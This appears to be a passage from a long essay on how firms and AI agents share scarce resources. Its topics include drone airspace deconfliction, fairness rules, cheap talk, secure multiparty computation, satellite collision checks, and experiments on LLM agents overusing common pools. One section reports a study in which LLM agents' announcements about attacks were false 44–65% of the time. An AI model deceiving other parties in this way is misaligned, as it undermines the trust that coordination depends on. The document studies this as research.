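Wing and Flytrex compete to deliver by drone in the suburbs of Dallas and Fort Worth. In the suburb of Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations, and in Little Elm, Wing's routes regularly cross Flytrex's delivery area. The two companies' systems exchange plans under F3548-21 as part of a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluation in which 17 service suppliers and operators were taking part in January 2026.

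The figures come from a Flytrex press release, which sUAS News published as *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). Its headline, from June, gives nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators. The text gives a total of about 8,000 for Flytrex and Wing in January and February, with daily flights more than tripling between the two months. Both companies flew on 30 of 31 active days, and their operating times overlapped by more than ten hours a day. Flytrex claims that the system resolved every conflict between plans before take-off and that no conflicts occurred in the air.

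No outside body has confirmed that claim in the release, and Flytrex doesn't say how many plans had to change, how long the delays were or which company usually gave way. The case does show that direct competitors will exchange plans automatically, every day, when both need the same airspace. Both had good reason to cooperate, because a collision would hurt both companies and could lead the regulator to withdraw their permission to fly. A crawler operator that slows a website down for its rivals faces no comparable loss.

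### The wait for Part 108

A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would allow drones to fly routinely beyond their operators' sight. According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, the rule also covers supporting services such as drone traffic management, so the final version could affect who has to take part in exchanges like the one in Dallas.

More than half of the public comments concerned the proposal's treatment of crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, which would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. Exceptions would include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and those above the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on the subject until 11 February 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later reported gaps in the agency's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

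Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal, which appeared on 7 August 2025, to issue a final rule, so the rule was due by 7 December 2026. Before that deadline, AVweb reported that the rule had been under review since 10 July at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. The FAA had not yet issued it.

### The advantage of filing first

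Under the steps above, the company that registers its plan first keeps it, and later companies must work around it. European law makes this explicit by requiring suppliers to serve ordinary flights on a first-come, first-served basis. Air traffic controllers have long used this rule for aircraft physically queuing for a runway, but when applied to plans, the seemingly neutral rule favours companies that can plan earlier. A company that inspects farmland may know its flights days ahead, while one that delivers hot food learns of them a few minutes before take-off.

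The two-firm example from the start shows how much a firm can gain by committing first. When the firms choose at the same time, each takes 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm can register 6 units before the second chooses, the second does best by taking 3. The first then earns 18 and the second 9, and total use rises from 8 to 9. Each firm therefore wants to register first, and if both commit to 6 at once, neither earns anything.

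Evans, Egorov and Munn, in *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, measured this advantage in a simulation. In one version, two companies delivered parcels to the same area from warehouses 12 kilometres apart. In the other, two air taxi companies served the same seven landing sites. One company filed each flight at the moment it wanted to leave, while the other filed up to 30 minutes earlier. Whoever filed later had to delay take-off until the route was clear. These were the average delays when the early company filed 30 minutes ahead:

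| Flights requested by each company | Delay with no rival | Early company's delay | Late company's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels, 25 an hour | Under 1 second | Close to zero | At most 9 seconds |
| Parcels, 250 an hour | About 6 minutes | Just over 30 minutes | Over 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Air taxis, 25 an hour | Under 1 second | Close to zero | At most 7 seconds |
| Air taxis, 250 an hour | 43 seconds | About 1 minute | Over 20 minutes |

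With 25 parcel flights an hour each, the early company needed only a seven-and-a-half-minute head start in filing to fly almost as if it had no rival. With 100 an hour each, it needed about 15 minutes. The late company's average delay at that level was still under two minutes, so the advantage became a serious problem only in the heaviest traffic.

The longest delays in the simulation are probably exaggerated, because the drones could wait but not change their routes, and all of a company's parcels left from one warehouse, which became a bottleneck. On the other hand, the simulation compared exact flight paths, while real suppliers may reserve whole blocks of airspace, which would fill the sky at lower traffic levels.

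Evans and colleagues also scored each case for fairness from 0 to 1, by dividing the geometric mean of the two companies' delay costs by the ordinary mean. The delays themselves are a better guide, because this score depends heavily on how one counts the cost of a delay. Evans and colleagues assumed that short delays hardly matter and long ones matter a great deal, which gave the heaviest parcel traffic a score below 0.6. If cost instead rises in proportion to delay, that case scores 0.85 and the lightest traffic scores 0.35, although nobody in the lightest traffic waits more than 9 seconds on average.

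Traffic in Dallas seems well below the levels at which filing order caused long delays. If 10,000 flights a month were spread evenly over two sites and ten hours a day, each site would see about 17 an hour, while the lightest simulated traffic was 50 an hour for the two companies together. Sachs and colleagues nonetheless warn against waiting for traffic to grow, because companies will by then have built their systems around the existing rule.

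### Plans that are not quite true

Prioritising plans by filing order also gives companies a reason to file plans they don't mean to follow. An operator could reserve a popular corridor every afternoon and decide later whether to use it. It could also claim much larger blocks of airspace than its drones need, to keep a competitor out. Sachs and colleagues suggest that regulators tie every reservation to a specific flight and set the size of the blocks by how accurately a drone can navigate. Somebody would then have to check that the flights take place, and it would have to be settled who monitors and penalises the companies.

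U.S. airlines once withheld plans for a similar reason. When bad weather reduced an airport's capacity, the FAA assigned landing slots by each flight's estimated time of arrival. An airline that reported a delay or cancellation could lose its slot, so airlines stopped reporting them. The FAA and the airlines then changed the system so that an airline could keep a delayed or cancelled flight's slot and use it for another of its flights. Evans and colleagues think drone traffic may need similar incentives for truthful reports.

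A firm's plans can be private information too. An airline knows before anyone else that it will cancel a flight, just as a bidder knows what a slot is worth to it. A protocol that collects plans instead of values still needs a rule that makes it in each firm's best interest to report its true plan.

The first suppliers in an area can also shut out later ones without filing anything false. Sachs and colleagues describe two suppliers that reserve very large blocks while traffic is light and agree privately to fly at different times or over different parts of a city. A third supplier could follow the same standard and still find few open routes and nobody willing to renegotiate.

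### Other ways to decide who gives way

One remedy is to stop rewarding early filing beyond a certain point. European planners have proposed a cut-off called the "reasonable time to act". If the cut-off is ten minutes before take-off, a plan filed half an hour ahead has no priority over one filed eleven minutes ahead. An operator that can't plan ten minutes ahead would still lose out, and the suppliers would need another rule for choosing among the plans filed in time.

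*Scalable U-Space Authorization Workflow enabling Fairness and Capacity Management* (Carramiñana, Besada and colleagues, 2024) supplies such a rule. When an operator files a plan, its supplier reports at once whether the plan conflicts with others and can estimate its chance of approval. At the cut-off, the supplier freezes the list of competing plans and gives the operator a short period to adjust. It then approves or rejects the flight, and ordinary traffic can't change the decision afterwards.

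Each operator may have a limited number of flights in the top-priority queue at once. In the version tested, the limit is the airspace's capacity divided by the number of operators. If 40 drones can fly at once and there are four operators, each gets ten top-priority places, and its other flights join a second queue for whatever room is left. In simulations, filing order had less influence on which flights gained approval. But an operator might get a second share of places by registering a subsidiary. European law would also have to change, because it requires suppliers to decide as soon as an operator files.

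The caps treat all of an operator's flights alike. *A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management* (2025), also from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, replaces them with budgets. It describes a central service that gives each operator a limited number of tokens to spend on raising the priority of particular flights. A flight through crowded airspace can require more tokens.

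Suppose a company receives 20 tokens a day, and giving a flight top priority takes two tokens in quiet airspace and five in a crowded corridor. The company can send four urgent flights through the corridor, or ten through quiet airspace. If it marks a routine parcel as urgent, it has fewer tokens for a medicine delivery later, so it has a reason to rank its flights honestly, and it never has to explain the ranking. But token spending doesn't show whether its most urgent flight matters more than a rival's, because spending also depends on how many tokens each company received. The authority has to decide those amounts without knowing the companies' needs.

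Money would allow comparisons between companies, and some researchers have proposed auctioning whole corridors. The winner would have the certainty it needs to invest and could resell its rights to a more efficient operator. Sachs and colleagues object that a winner might leave a corridor empty to keep competitors out, or that the richest company might gain a monopoly. Short licences would limit these risks but suit scheduled flights better than on-demand deliveries. Under another proposal, operators would bid for individual blocks along a route and see current prices on a shared map.

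A charge for each flight, like a toll that rises with traffic, would let any operator fly if it paid for the delay it caused. Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone would have a sound basis for setting the price. The same lack of knowledge makes an ordinary Pigouvian tax inaccurate, although an authority that could measure delays would know at least part of the harm.

The choice also depends on what people consider fair. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) reports that some people think auctions are fair because only the bids count, while others think they are unfair because some operators have much more money. People also disagree about filing order, since everyone has the same chance to be first but not the same ability to plan ahead. Exchanging plans does not settle whether an authority should make the worst-off operator as well off as possible or accept a larger loss for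 one operator if the others gain enough.

### The Ripple Effect Protocol

A drone's operational intent states what the drone will do, but not what it would do if circumstances changed. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents send each decision with a "sensitivity", a statement of how that decision would change under other conditions. In their supply-chain example, an agent that orders 120 units adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10 per cent.

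In each round, an agent reads its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities, then makes its own decision and writes its sensitivity. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities and uses them to update shared figures, such as a sustainable catch, which guide the next round. It can use a formula to combine numbers or a language model to summarise text. When the whole group must agree on one figure, the protocol can take the median of the agents' proposals.

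Chopra and colleagues tested this in a fishing game with 12 companies over eight seasons. In the comparison group, agents told one another their decisions and reasoning but didn't send sensitivities. With the protocol, an index of sustainability was 25.2 per cent higher and a measure of the fish population's health was 28.9 per cent higher. The agents also avoided the 2.5 per cent financial loss that the comparison group suffered.

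The protocol delayed the fish stock's collapse but didn't prevent it. The stock stayed above the level the researchers considered viable for two seasons longer than in the comparison group. The results are averages over only five trials. The paper's description of its methods also gives five to eight agents and 20 rounds, which doesn't match the experiment it reports. All the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

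The protocol succeeded more clearly where the agents shared a goal. In a simulated supply chain, it reduced total costs by 41.8 per cent, and the agents recovered from a sudden rise in demand within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. When agents had to agree on a time and price for a cinema trip, 70 to 75 per cent reached agreement, compared with at most 35 per cent in the comparison group. In both tasks the agents mainly needed to predict one another, and none gained by misleading the rest.

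The fishing companies had competing interests, but the experiment didn't include agents that set out to exploit the protocol. Chopra and colleagues say their work assumes "cooperative, non-malicious agents" and leave false sensitivities to future research. They still conclude that openness lets trust develop without enforcement. In one of their sample messages, an agent offers to keep its fleet small if others do the same. In the two-firm example, an agent could send that message, wait for its rival to take 3 units and then profit by taking 4.5.

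Taking the median protects the group against a single extreme proposal. If five agents propose catches of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9, the average is 4.2 but the median is 3. The median offers no protection if three of the five exaggerate, and it can't stop an agent from agreeing to 3 and catching more.

Sharing even an honest sensitivity can leave an agent worse off. In the two-firm example, an agent that truthfully reports its best reply reveals that it will give up half a unit for every extra unit its rival takes. The rival can then take 6 and leave it with 3, just as if the rival had filed first. An agent that promises to take 3 only while its rival does the same gives the rival a reason to hold back, but it can keep that promise only if it can see what the rival actually took.

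## Can private information be used without being trusted or exposed?

Auctions and contracts work best when firms report their true values, and the oil companies' talks often failed because each firm had its own private estimate of its leases' value. Drone companies can coordinate while sharing less information, but even an operational intent can help a rival work out where a company's orders come from. Firms therefore have reason to hide or distort their figures, since doing so may get them a better deal and keep useful information from competitors.

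Checking that private information is true and keeping it secret are separate problems with separate solutions. Audited accounts are probably true, but anyone who reads them learns the firm's costs. A firm can keep its bid secret by encrypting it, but the bid may still be a lie.

### Messages that cost nothing

The simplest way to learn a firm's needs is to ask. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, nobody can check it and it commits the sender to nothing. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things.

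Suppose a website sets a crawler's request limit after the crawler's agent reports how many requests per second it needs. The need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The website wants the limit to equal the need, while the agent wants it to be 10 higher, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual limit and the one it wants. If the website believed every report, the agent would report 10 more than it needs. If the website then subtracted 10 from each report, the agent would report 20 more than it needs, so the website can't rely on exact reports.

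Vague reports can be trusted. In the most informative equilibrium, the agent reports only "low", for a need below 30, or "high", for a need from 30 to 100. The website sets the limit at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An agent that needs exactly 30 wants a limit of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Agents that need less prefer 15 and agents that need more prefer 65, so none gains by lying. But the website can't distinguish a need of 31 from a need of 100.

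The wider the gap between what the two sides want, the less the reports can convey:

| Extra requests the agent wants | Most reports with distinct meanings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

Even when the gap is small, there is another equilibrium in which the website ignores every report and the agent has no reason to make its reports informative.

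Two drone companies that want to avoid a collision have nearly the same interest, so simple messages can work well for them. Firms dividing a limited resource have interests that conflict more. In the earlier two-firm example, both firms would claim the higher figure, so nobody could learn anything from their claims.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender lies whenever lying benefits it. People are often more honest, and the groups in Ostrom's laboratory experiments did much better after making promises that nobody enforced. Experiments are needed to find out whether LLM agents behave more like those people or like the sender in the model.

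### False announcements by LLM agents

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested this in a game about a shared biosphere. Each run lasted up to 40 turns and had 20 agents, all using OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini. The agents built up industry and armies, and each could attack its neighbours, of which it had about five. Polluting industry depleted the biosphere, as did armies too large for an agent's green industry to offset. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The researchers also falsely told the agents that they could restore it.

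In the main tests, each agent announced whether it would attack on the next turn and, if so, whom. Each of the roughly 18,700 announcements counted as a lie if it didn't match what the agent then did. By this measure, 44 per cent of announcements were lies when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65 per cent when the instructions allowed it. Most of the lies were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 per cent of announcements.

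Some of these mismatches were probably changes of plan, since agents chose their actions after seeing the new state of the game. But that doesn't easily explain why permission to lie raised the mismatch rate by 21 percentage points.

The announcements went with a healthier biosphere, even though so many were false:

| What the agents had | Biosphere left at the end | Agents that survived |
|---|---|---|
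| No announcements | 26% | 65% |
| Announcements | 40% | 26% |
| Announcements and permission to lie | 46% | 40% |
| Announcements and a record of neighbours' honesty | 54% | 32% |
| All three | 61% | 47% |

Agents that were allowed to lie also attacked more often, and each battle destroyed military forces on both sides. Large armies depleted the biosphere, so the fighting may have saved some of it, and this doesn't show that lying protects a resource. The record of neighbours' honesty didn't reduce the overall rate of lying, but none of the runs that included it ended in extinction, compared with 13 per cent of those with announcements and no record.

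In a further test, the researchers told some agents how much of the biosphere remained. When the biosphere started large, those agents left 57 per cent of it, while agents without the information left 73 per cent. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the information reduced depletion, so the result needs repeating.

The study came out of a five-day workshop and used one small model with few runs per setting. It measured lies about attacks, so it can't show how often agents would exaggerate their need for a resource. But it gives designers a reason not to assume that agents' announcements are true just because nobody told the agents to lie.

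### Disclosure with conditions attached

The VCG payments described earlier make honesty profitable. Another approach is to ask for proof. Suppose an auditor can certify each firm's needs, and firms with greater needs get more of the resource. The neediest firm will show its certificate. Everyone will then assume that the silent firms need less, so the next neediest will show its certificate too, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling, and under the right conditions it leads firms to disclose everything voluntarily.

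Unravelling can fail when proof reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over territory. One has a strong army and could get a better offer by letting the other's inspectors confirm this. But the inspectors would also find the army's weak point, which the other country could then attack. The strong country therefore refuses inspection, and if its rival thinks the army is probably weak, they go to war. A drone company has a similar problem if its only proof that it needs a corridor is an order book that lists its customers.

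In Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a program that can examine the other side's program before revealing anything. The program discloses verified facts only if the other program will do the same and then respond in an agreed way. Otherwise, it withholds the facts from that rival and carries out a punishment.

In the earlier example, the firms' figures were 16 and 12, and equal quotas earned them 30 and 18. Their programs could commit to opening both firms' books, giving all 8 units to the firm with the higher figure and having it pay the other firm 26. The firms would then earn 38 and 26, or 8 more each. If the second firm's program would use the books to poach customers, the first firm's program could detect this in advance and keep the books closed.

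Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that programs like these always have an efficient equilibrium. More generally, the programs can support any feasible outcome in which each player, given its private information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. Because firms have to prove their costs, this avoids the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem, in which a seller with low costs can pretend to have high ones. The firms still have to choose among many ways of dividing the gain, and they may disagree about which is fair.

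Each program could wait forever to see what the other does. To prevent this, the programs have a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without finishing their checks, and a shared random signal makes them do so together. A cheat can exploit this, but if the chance is 1 per cent, cheating gains at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff anyone can get in the game.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each firm must be able to read its rival's program and be sure that this is the program that will run. The programs' commitments must be binding, and firms must be able to withhold facts but not fake them. Di Giovanni and Clifton say that no current institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that these conditions require. They also note that a program's code might reveal the facts its owner wants to protect. They suggest storing those facts separately, or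 letting copies of the agents examine one another inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out a secret.

Verifying the facts is probably the hardest requirement, because better software alone can't meet it. Reading a firm's program shows what the program would do with a figure of 16, but not whether 16 is the right figure. Someone has to inspect the wells, read the meter or audit the accounts, and both firms have to trust that person, although the scheme was supposed to work without a trusted third party. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness in commitments built on blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls. Software can carry out such a commitment exactly as written and still produce the wrong result if users give it false information.

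### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Secrecy is an easier problem. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties run a calculation, which can be as simple as addition, on their private figures without showing those figures to one another.

Suppose firms A, B and C used 20, 35 and 15 units of a resource and want to know only the total. They agree to keep just the last two digits of every sum, so that 120 counts as 20. Each firm splits its figure into three pieces, choosing the first two at random and the third so that the pieces add up to its figure. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other firms:

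| Firm and its use | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 | 62 | 91 | 67 |
| B: 35 | 48 | 5 | 82 |
| C: 15 | 77 | 30 | 8 |
| Sum of the column | 87 | 26 | 57 |

Each firm adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums, 87, 26 and 57, add up to 170, which counts as 70, the correct total. Firm A has seen only one random piece of B's figure and one of C's, and it can't learn anything about either figure from the piece it has seen.

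A does learn that its two rivals used 50 between them, because it can subtract its own 20 from the total. If there were only two firms, each could work out the other's use exactly. If A and B shared their figures, they could work out that C used 15.

The firms can calculate almost anything in this way, including the winner of an auction. Adding secret numbers is fast because each firm works on its own pieces. Multiplying or comparing them requires the firms to exchange more messages, which can make a complicated calculation slow. The simplest versions assume that every participant follows the steps correctly, though participants may study whatever they receive. Stronger versions can catch a participant that breaks the rules, but they need more computation.

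An auction with encrypted bids can use firms' private information without having to trust or expose it. The payment rule gives firms a reason to bid honestly, and the encryption hides their bids, even from the auctioneer.

### Proving that use is below the limit

Sometimes rivals only want to know that a firm has kept to its quota and don't need a total. The firm can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

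Suppose the quota is 100 units and a firm has used 83. One kind of proof works as follows:

1. The firm publishes a commitment to its figure, which is a scrambled version that hides the 83 but that the firm can't later pass off as a different number.
2. It subtracts 83 from 100 and writes the remaining 17 in binary, as 16 + 1. It publishes seven more commitments, one for each binary digit.
3. It proves that every hidden digit is 0 or 1, and that together the digits make up the difference between 100 and the hidden figure. To do so, it answers an unpredictable mathematical challenge that a firm with invalid digits would have almost no chance of passing.

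If the firm had used 110 units, the difference would be −10, which seven binary digits cannot represent. Its rivals therefore learn that it used at most 100 units, but not whether it used 83 or 3.

A proof about one number takes a computer a fraction of a second. A proof that a firm's agent ran a particular AI model takes much more computation. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such proofs made running the model 10 to 20 times slower. They also noted that most working systems relied on catching and penalising violations instead. Many of these researchers worked for blockchain companies and foundations, which have an interest in these methods.

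### The Danish sugar-beet auction

In 2008, Danish farmers used secure multiparty computation to trade the right to grow sugar beets. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, who built the system, described it in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (2009) as the first large-scale practical use of the method.

Several thousand farmers had contracts to supply beets to Danisco, Denmark's only beet processor. The European Union sharply reduced its support for beet production, so the contracts needed to move to the farms that could grow beets most profitably. The farmers were reluctant to let Danisco run an auction, since their bids would reveal their finances and productivity to a company that was renegotiating their contracts. But an auction without Danisco was also unacceptable, because Danisco administered the contracts and some of them served as security for debts that farmers owed it.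 Hiring a consultancy that everyone trusted would have been very expensive.

Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers therefore each ran one of three computers. Every farmer could state how much he would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. His computer split the bid into encrypted pieces for the three machines, none of which could read a bid on its own. Together the machines searched for the price at which supply matched demand, halving the range of possible prices with each secret comparison, so they needed only about 12. They then revealed that price and how much each farmer would trade at it.

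The auction drew 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. The organisers later ran it again. In a survey of farmers who had bid, 78 per cent agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important.

The system hid the bids but did nothing to make farmers bid honestly. It probably didn't need to, because a single farmer among so many has little influence on the price and so little to gain by misstating his demand. Two drone companies bidding for a corridor would have much more influence. The three organisations running the computers also trusted one another to follow the steps, and any two of them could have combined their pieces to read every bid.

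### Checking for satellite collisions

Satellite operators have an even stronger reason to cooperate. In 2009, a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided, producing more than 1,800 pieces of debris over 10 centimetres across. But operators often keep precise orbits secret. *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) explains that orbital data can reveal whether a satellite still works and how long it is likely to last, and could help an enemy attack it.

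*High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) followed up a 2014 RAND Corporation proposal to calculate the risk of a satellite collision without sharing orbits. Each operator enters its satellite's position, velocity and size, and how uncertain the position is, and the protocol returns the probability of a collision. Hemenway and colleagues reported that this took only a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, even though the calculation is far more complicated than simple addition.

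The Estonian company Cybernetica built its own prototype in 2015, according to its article *a safer space*, and has since developed it into a system called ShareSat with the European Space Agency. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, explains that the system keeps orbits hidden but tells operators which two objects might collide, how likely a collision is and when the objects will be closest.

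Varkel also tested whether the system could accurately estimate a satellite's position between recorded points while the data stayed secret. On real trajectories, the best method was off by an average of 3 centimetres, well within the 1-metre target. A straight-line estimate was off by 15 kilometres.

Adoption has been slower. In October 2025, ten years after the first prototype, Cybernetica (2025) had validated ShareSat only in a laboratory and was still looking for a collision-avoidance service to integrate it.

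### What encryption can't do

If firm B had entered 15 instead of 35 in the earlier sum, the calculation would have run correctly and given a total of 50. Secrecy makes such a lie harder to catch because nobody can compare B's figure with what they already know about B. A zero-knowledge proof has the same weakness, because it shows that the hidden number is below 100 but not that the firm actually used that amount. The other firms can confirm actual use only if the figure comes from a meter or auditor they trust.

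False reports matter less for satellites, because an operator that enters a false position puts its own satellite at risk. A crawler operator that understates its traffic gets more capacity without a similar risk.

Results can also reveal the private figures used to compute them. In the earlier airspace auction, A paid 9 for two slots because B and C valued one more slot at 5 and 4. Encryption could hide those bids, but A would still learn from its bill that they added up to 9. C would learn from its bill of 5 exactly what the best losing bid was.

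Repeated results reveal more than a single one. Suppose the three firms publish their total every day. It is 70 on Monday and 55 on Tuesday, when a storm grounds all of C's drones. If A and B flew as usual, everyone now knows that C normally uses 15. Similarly, an operator that could test any number of invented orbits against a rival's satellite might gradually locate it, because the collision probability rises only when an invented orbit passes close to the real one.

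The firms could limit the number of questions, publish totals less often or add a random error to each total. An error of about 10 units would make C's absence on Tuesday hard to spot. But if use stays the same and each day's error is independent, averaging 100 totals reduces the error to about 1 unit. The firms would therefore have to limit both the number of totals they publish and the accuracy of each one. Large errors also make the totals less useful for deciding when everyone should cut back.

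### How much disclosure is enough?

The answer depends partly on how much the firms differ. If everyone knows that the firms are identical, equal quotas are efficient, and each firm only has to prove that it kept to its quota. In one case where a firm secretly valued each unit more, equal quotas lost a quarter of the possible benefit, so learning the firms' true values could recover up to that quarter.

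Researchers could measure how much disclosure is needed to manage a real resource by giving the same agents more information in stages. The agents would begin with none, then see total use, then see proof that each firm had kept to its quota. After that they would send secret reports to an auction, and finally see everything. If earnings stopped rising at an early stage, the later disclosures would be unnecessary. Researchers should also give some agents a chance to profit from false reports, and record lies about needs separately from changes of plan.

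Farmers in the Danish survey said whether they valued confidentiality, but their answers couldn't show whether they would have bid differently without it. To measure the harm from exposure, an industry that holds regular auctions could encrypt the bids in a random selection of them and use a trusted auctioneer in the rest. If firms bid much the same in both kinds of auction and just as many took part, they would have little reason to pay for encryption. For satellites, the test is whether operators that now withhold their orbits would join a secure check, and whether it would find dangerous approaches that public tracking data miss.

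## Do AI agents restrain themselves, and what changes that?

Audits, encryption and payments would matter less if agents held back without them. One view is that capable agents will, because an agent that can work out how fast a fish stock regrows can also work out that overfishing now would leave it fewer fish next year. The opposing view is that agents will overuse resources as people do, but faster, because being better at calculation doesn't remove the incentive to take too much.

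In the two-firm example from the start, the efficient total is 6 units, but firms that each look after themselves end up at 8. Agents whose total stays close to 6 are restraining themselves, while agents at 8 are acting as self-interested firms would. Agents that go well past 8 are making a mistake that hurts even their own firms.

The early experiments used agents that learned by trial and error. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Julien Pérolat and colleagues put such agents in a simulated field where apples grew back faster when other apples remained nearby. The agents learned to gather quickly and stripped the field. Later they learned to knock rivals out of the game temporarily with a beam, and the apples recovered because fewer agents were gathering. The agents had learned to exclude one another more than to hold back.

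Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested LLM agents in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches separately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so a full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely. A group succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months. Most groups fished the lake out, and even the best model's groups survived less than 54 per cent of the time. Groups did much better when the agents could talk. The models tested are now old, but several later studies have reused the simulation.

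### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026, using groups of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each agent managed a site that had 7.25 kWh of spare electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night. Together the four sites were 11 kWh short, which they could draw from a shared reserve. An agent could also charge its own battery, give some of its surplus to the reserve or switch off part of its demand. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started at 30 kWh. Like the fish stock described earlier, it regrew fastest when half full.

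Each agent had instructions to keep its own site supplied. The instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to protect the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate. Each saw its own meter, its own battery and the state of the reserve, but not what the others stored, contributed or took.

The researchers varied how fast the reserve regrew. They then measured how far it fell below the half-full level, on average over 24 rounds:

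| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents preserved the reserve when it could regrow enough to cover everybody's full demand, which required no restraint. When it couldn't, all three models took too much. The agents emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs when regrowth was slowest. The sites then had to take emergency power from the grid, at least 93 per cent of it in the second half of the run, so the overuse also hurt the agents responsible for it.

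They could have avoided this by giving up less than half a kilowatt-hour per site each night, since a half-full reserve regrows by 9.17 kWh and leaves a shortfall of 1.83 kWh. Wear on the reserve would raise the shortfall slightly. The researchers also calculated what a planner would do if it chose one policy for all four sites to give the group the best service over time. The planner never let the reserve fall below half full in any of the four settings.

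Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion either, since self-interested users who are patient enough would preserve the reserve. The agents depleted it about as much as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated for users who value each round at only 0.90 to 0.92 of the one before, but the researchers don't claim the models discount the future at this rate. The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. People who couldn't talk to one another in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment also did worse than self-interest predicts.

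### Restraint that competition removes

A firm can instruct its agent to consider the group, but it may not keep doing so if its rivals earn more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied both the instruction and the pressure to drop it in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half the requests used words such as "prosocial", and half used words such as "self-interested". Each model described its strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a short program. The programs needed so little computation that up to 256 could play together. A firm could also read a program before using it.

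In the common-pool resource game, each agent chooses a restrained or an intensive harvest in each of 20 rounds. Its only information is how many agents chose restraint in the previous round. When the stock is full, a restrained harvest is worth 2 and an intensive one is worth 4. The stock recovers fully if everyone chooses restraint, but nothing is left if everyone harvests a full stock intensively.

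The larger the group, the less an agent's overuse reduces its own later harvests. If one agent takes 4 instead of 2 for a single round, everyone's next restrained harvest falls from 2 to 1.69 in a group of four, but only to about 1.98 in a group of 64.

The collective instructions worked to some extent. Groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's collective programs did well at every size. Gemini's did well in groups of four but achieved only half of the possible benefit in groups of 64.

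Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who compared their earnings with those of random others and tended to copy the model and instructions of anyone who had earned more. These were the results after 2,000 rounds of copying:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Benefit achieved | Collective users, groups of 64 | Benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting a shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
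| Paying into a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes half the group | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Some groups of four consist by chance entirely of collective agents, and these groups can do so well that other users copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64, where selfish agents usually earn more than the restrained agents around them.

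These simulated users copied whatever had the highest payoff, and they had no contracts, reputations or loyalty to a supplier. The speed of the decline also depends on how readily users copy. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the results as a warning about risks, not a forecast. Still, the results suggest that training a model to hold back isn't enough, since the firm that deploys it can instruct it differently after a bad quarter.

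### One agent for everyone, or one each

The games above use abstract payoffs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead tested agents on office tasks with software tools. It compared a single agent serving all users with a team that had one agent per user.

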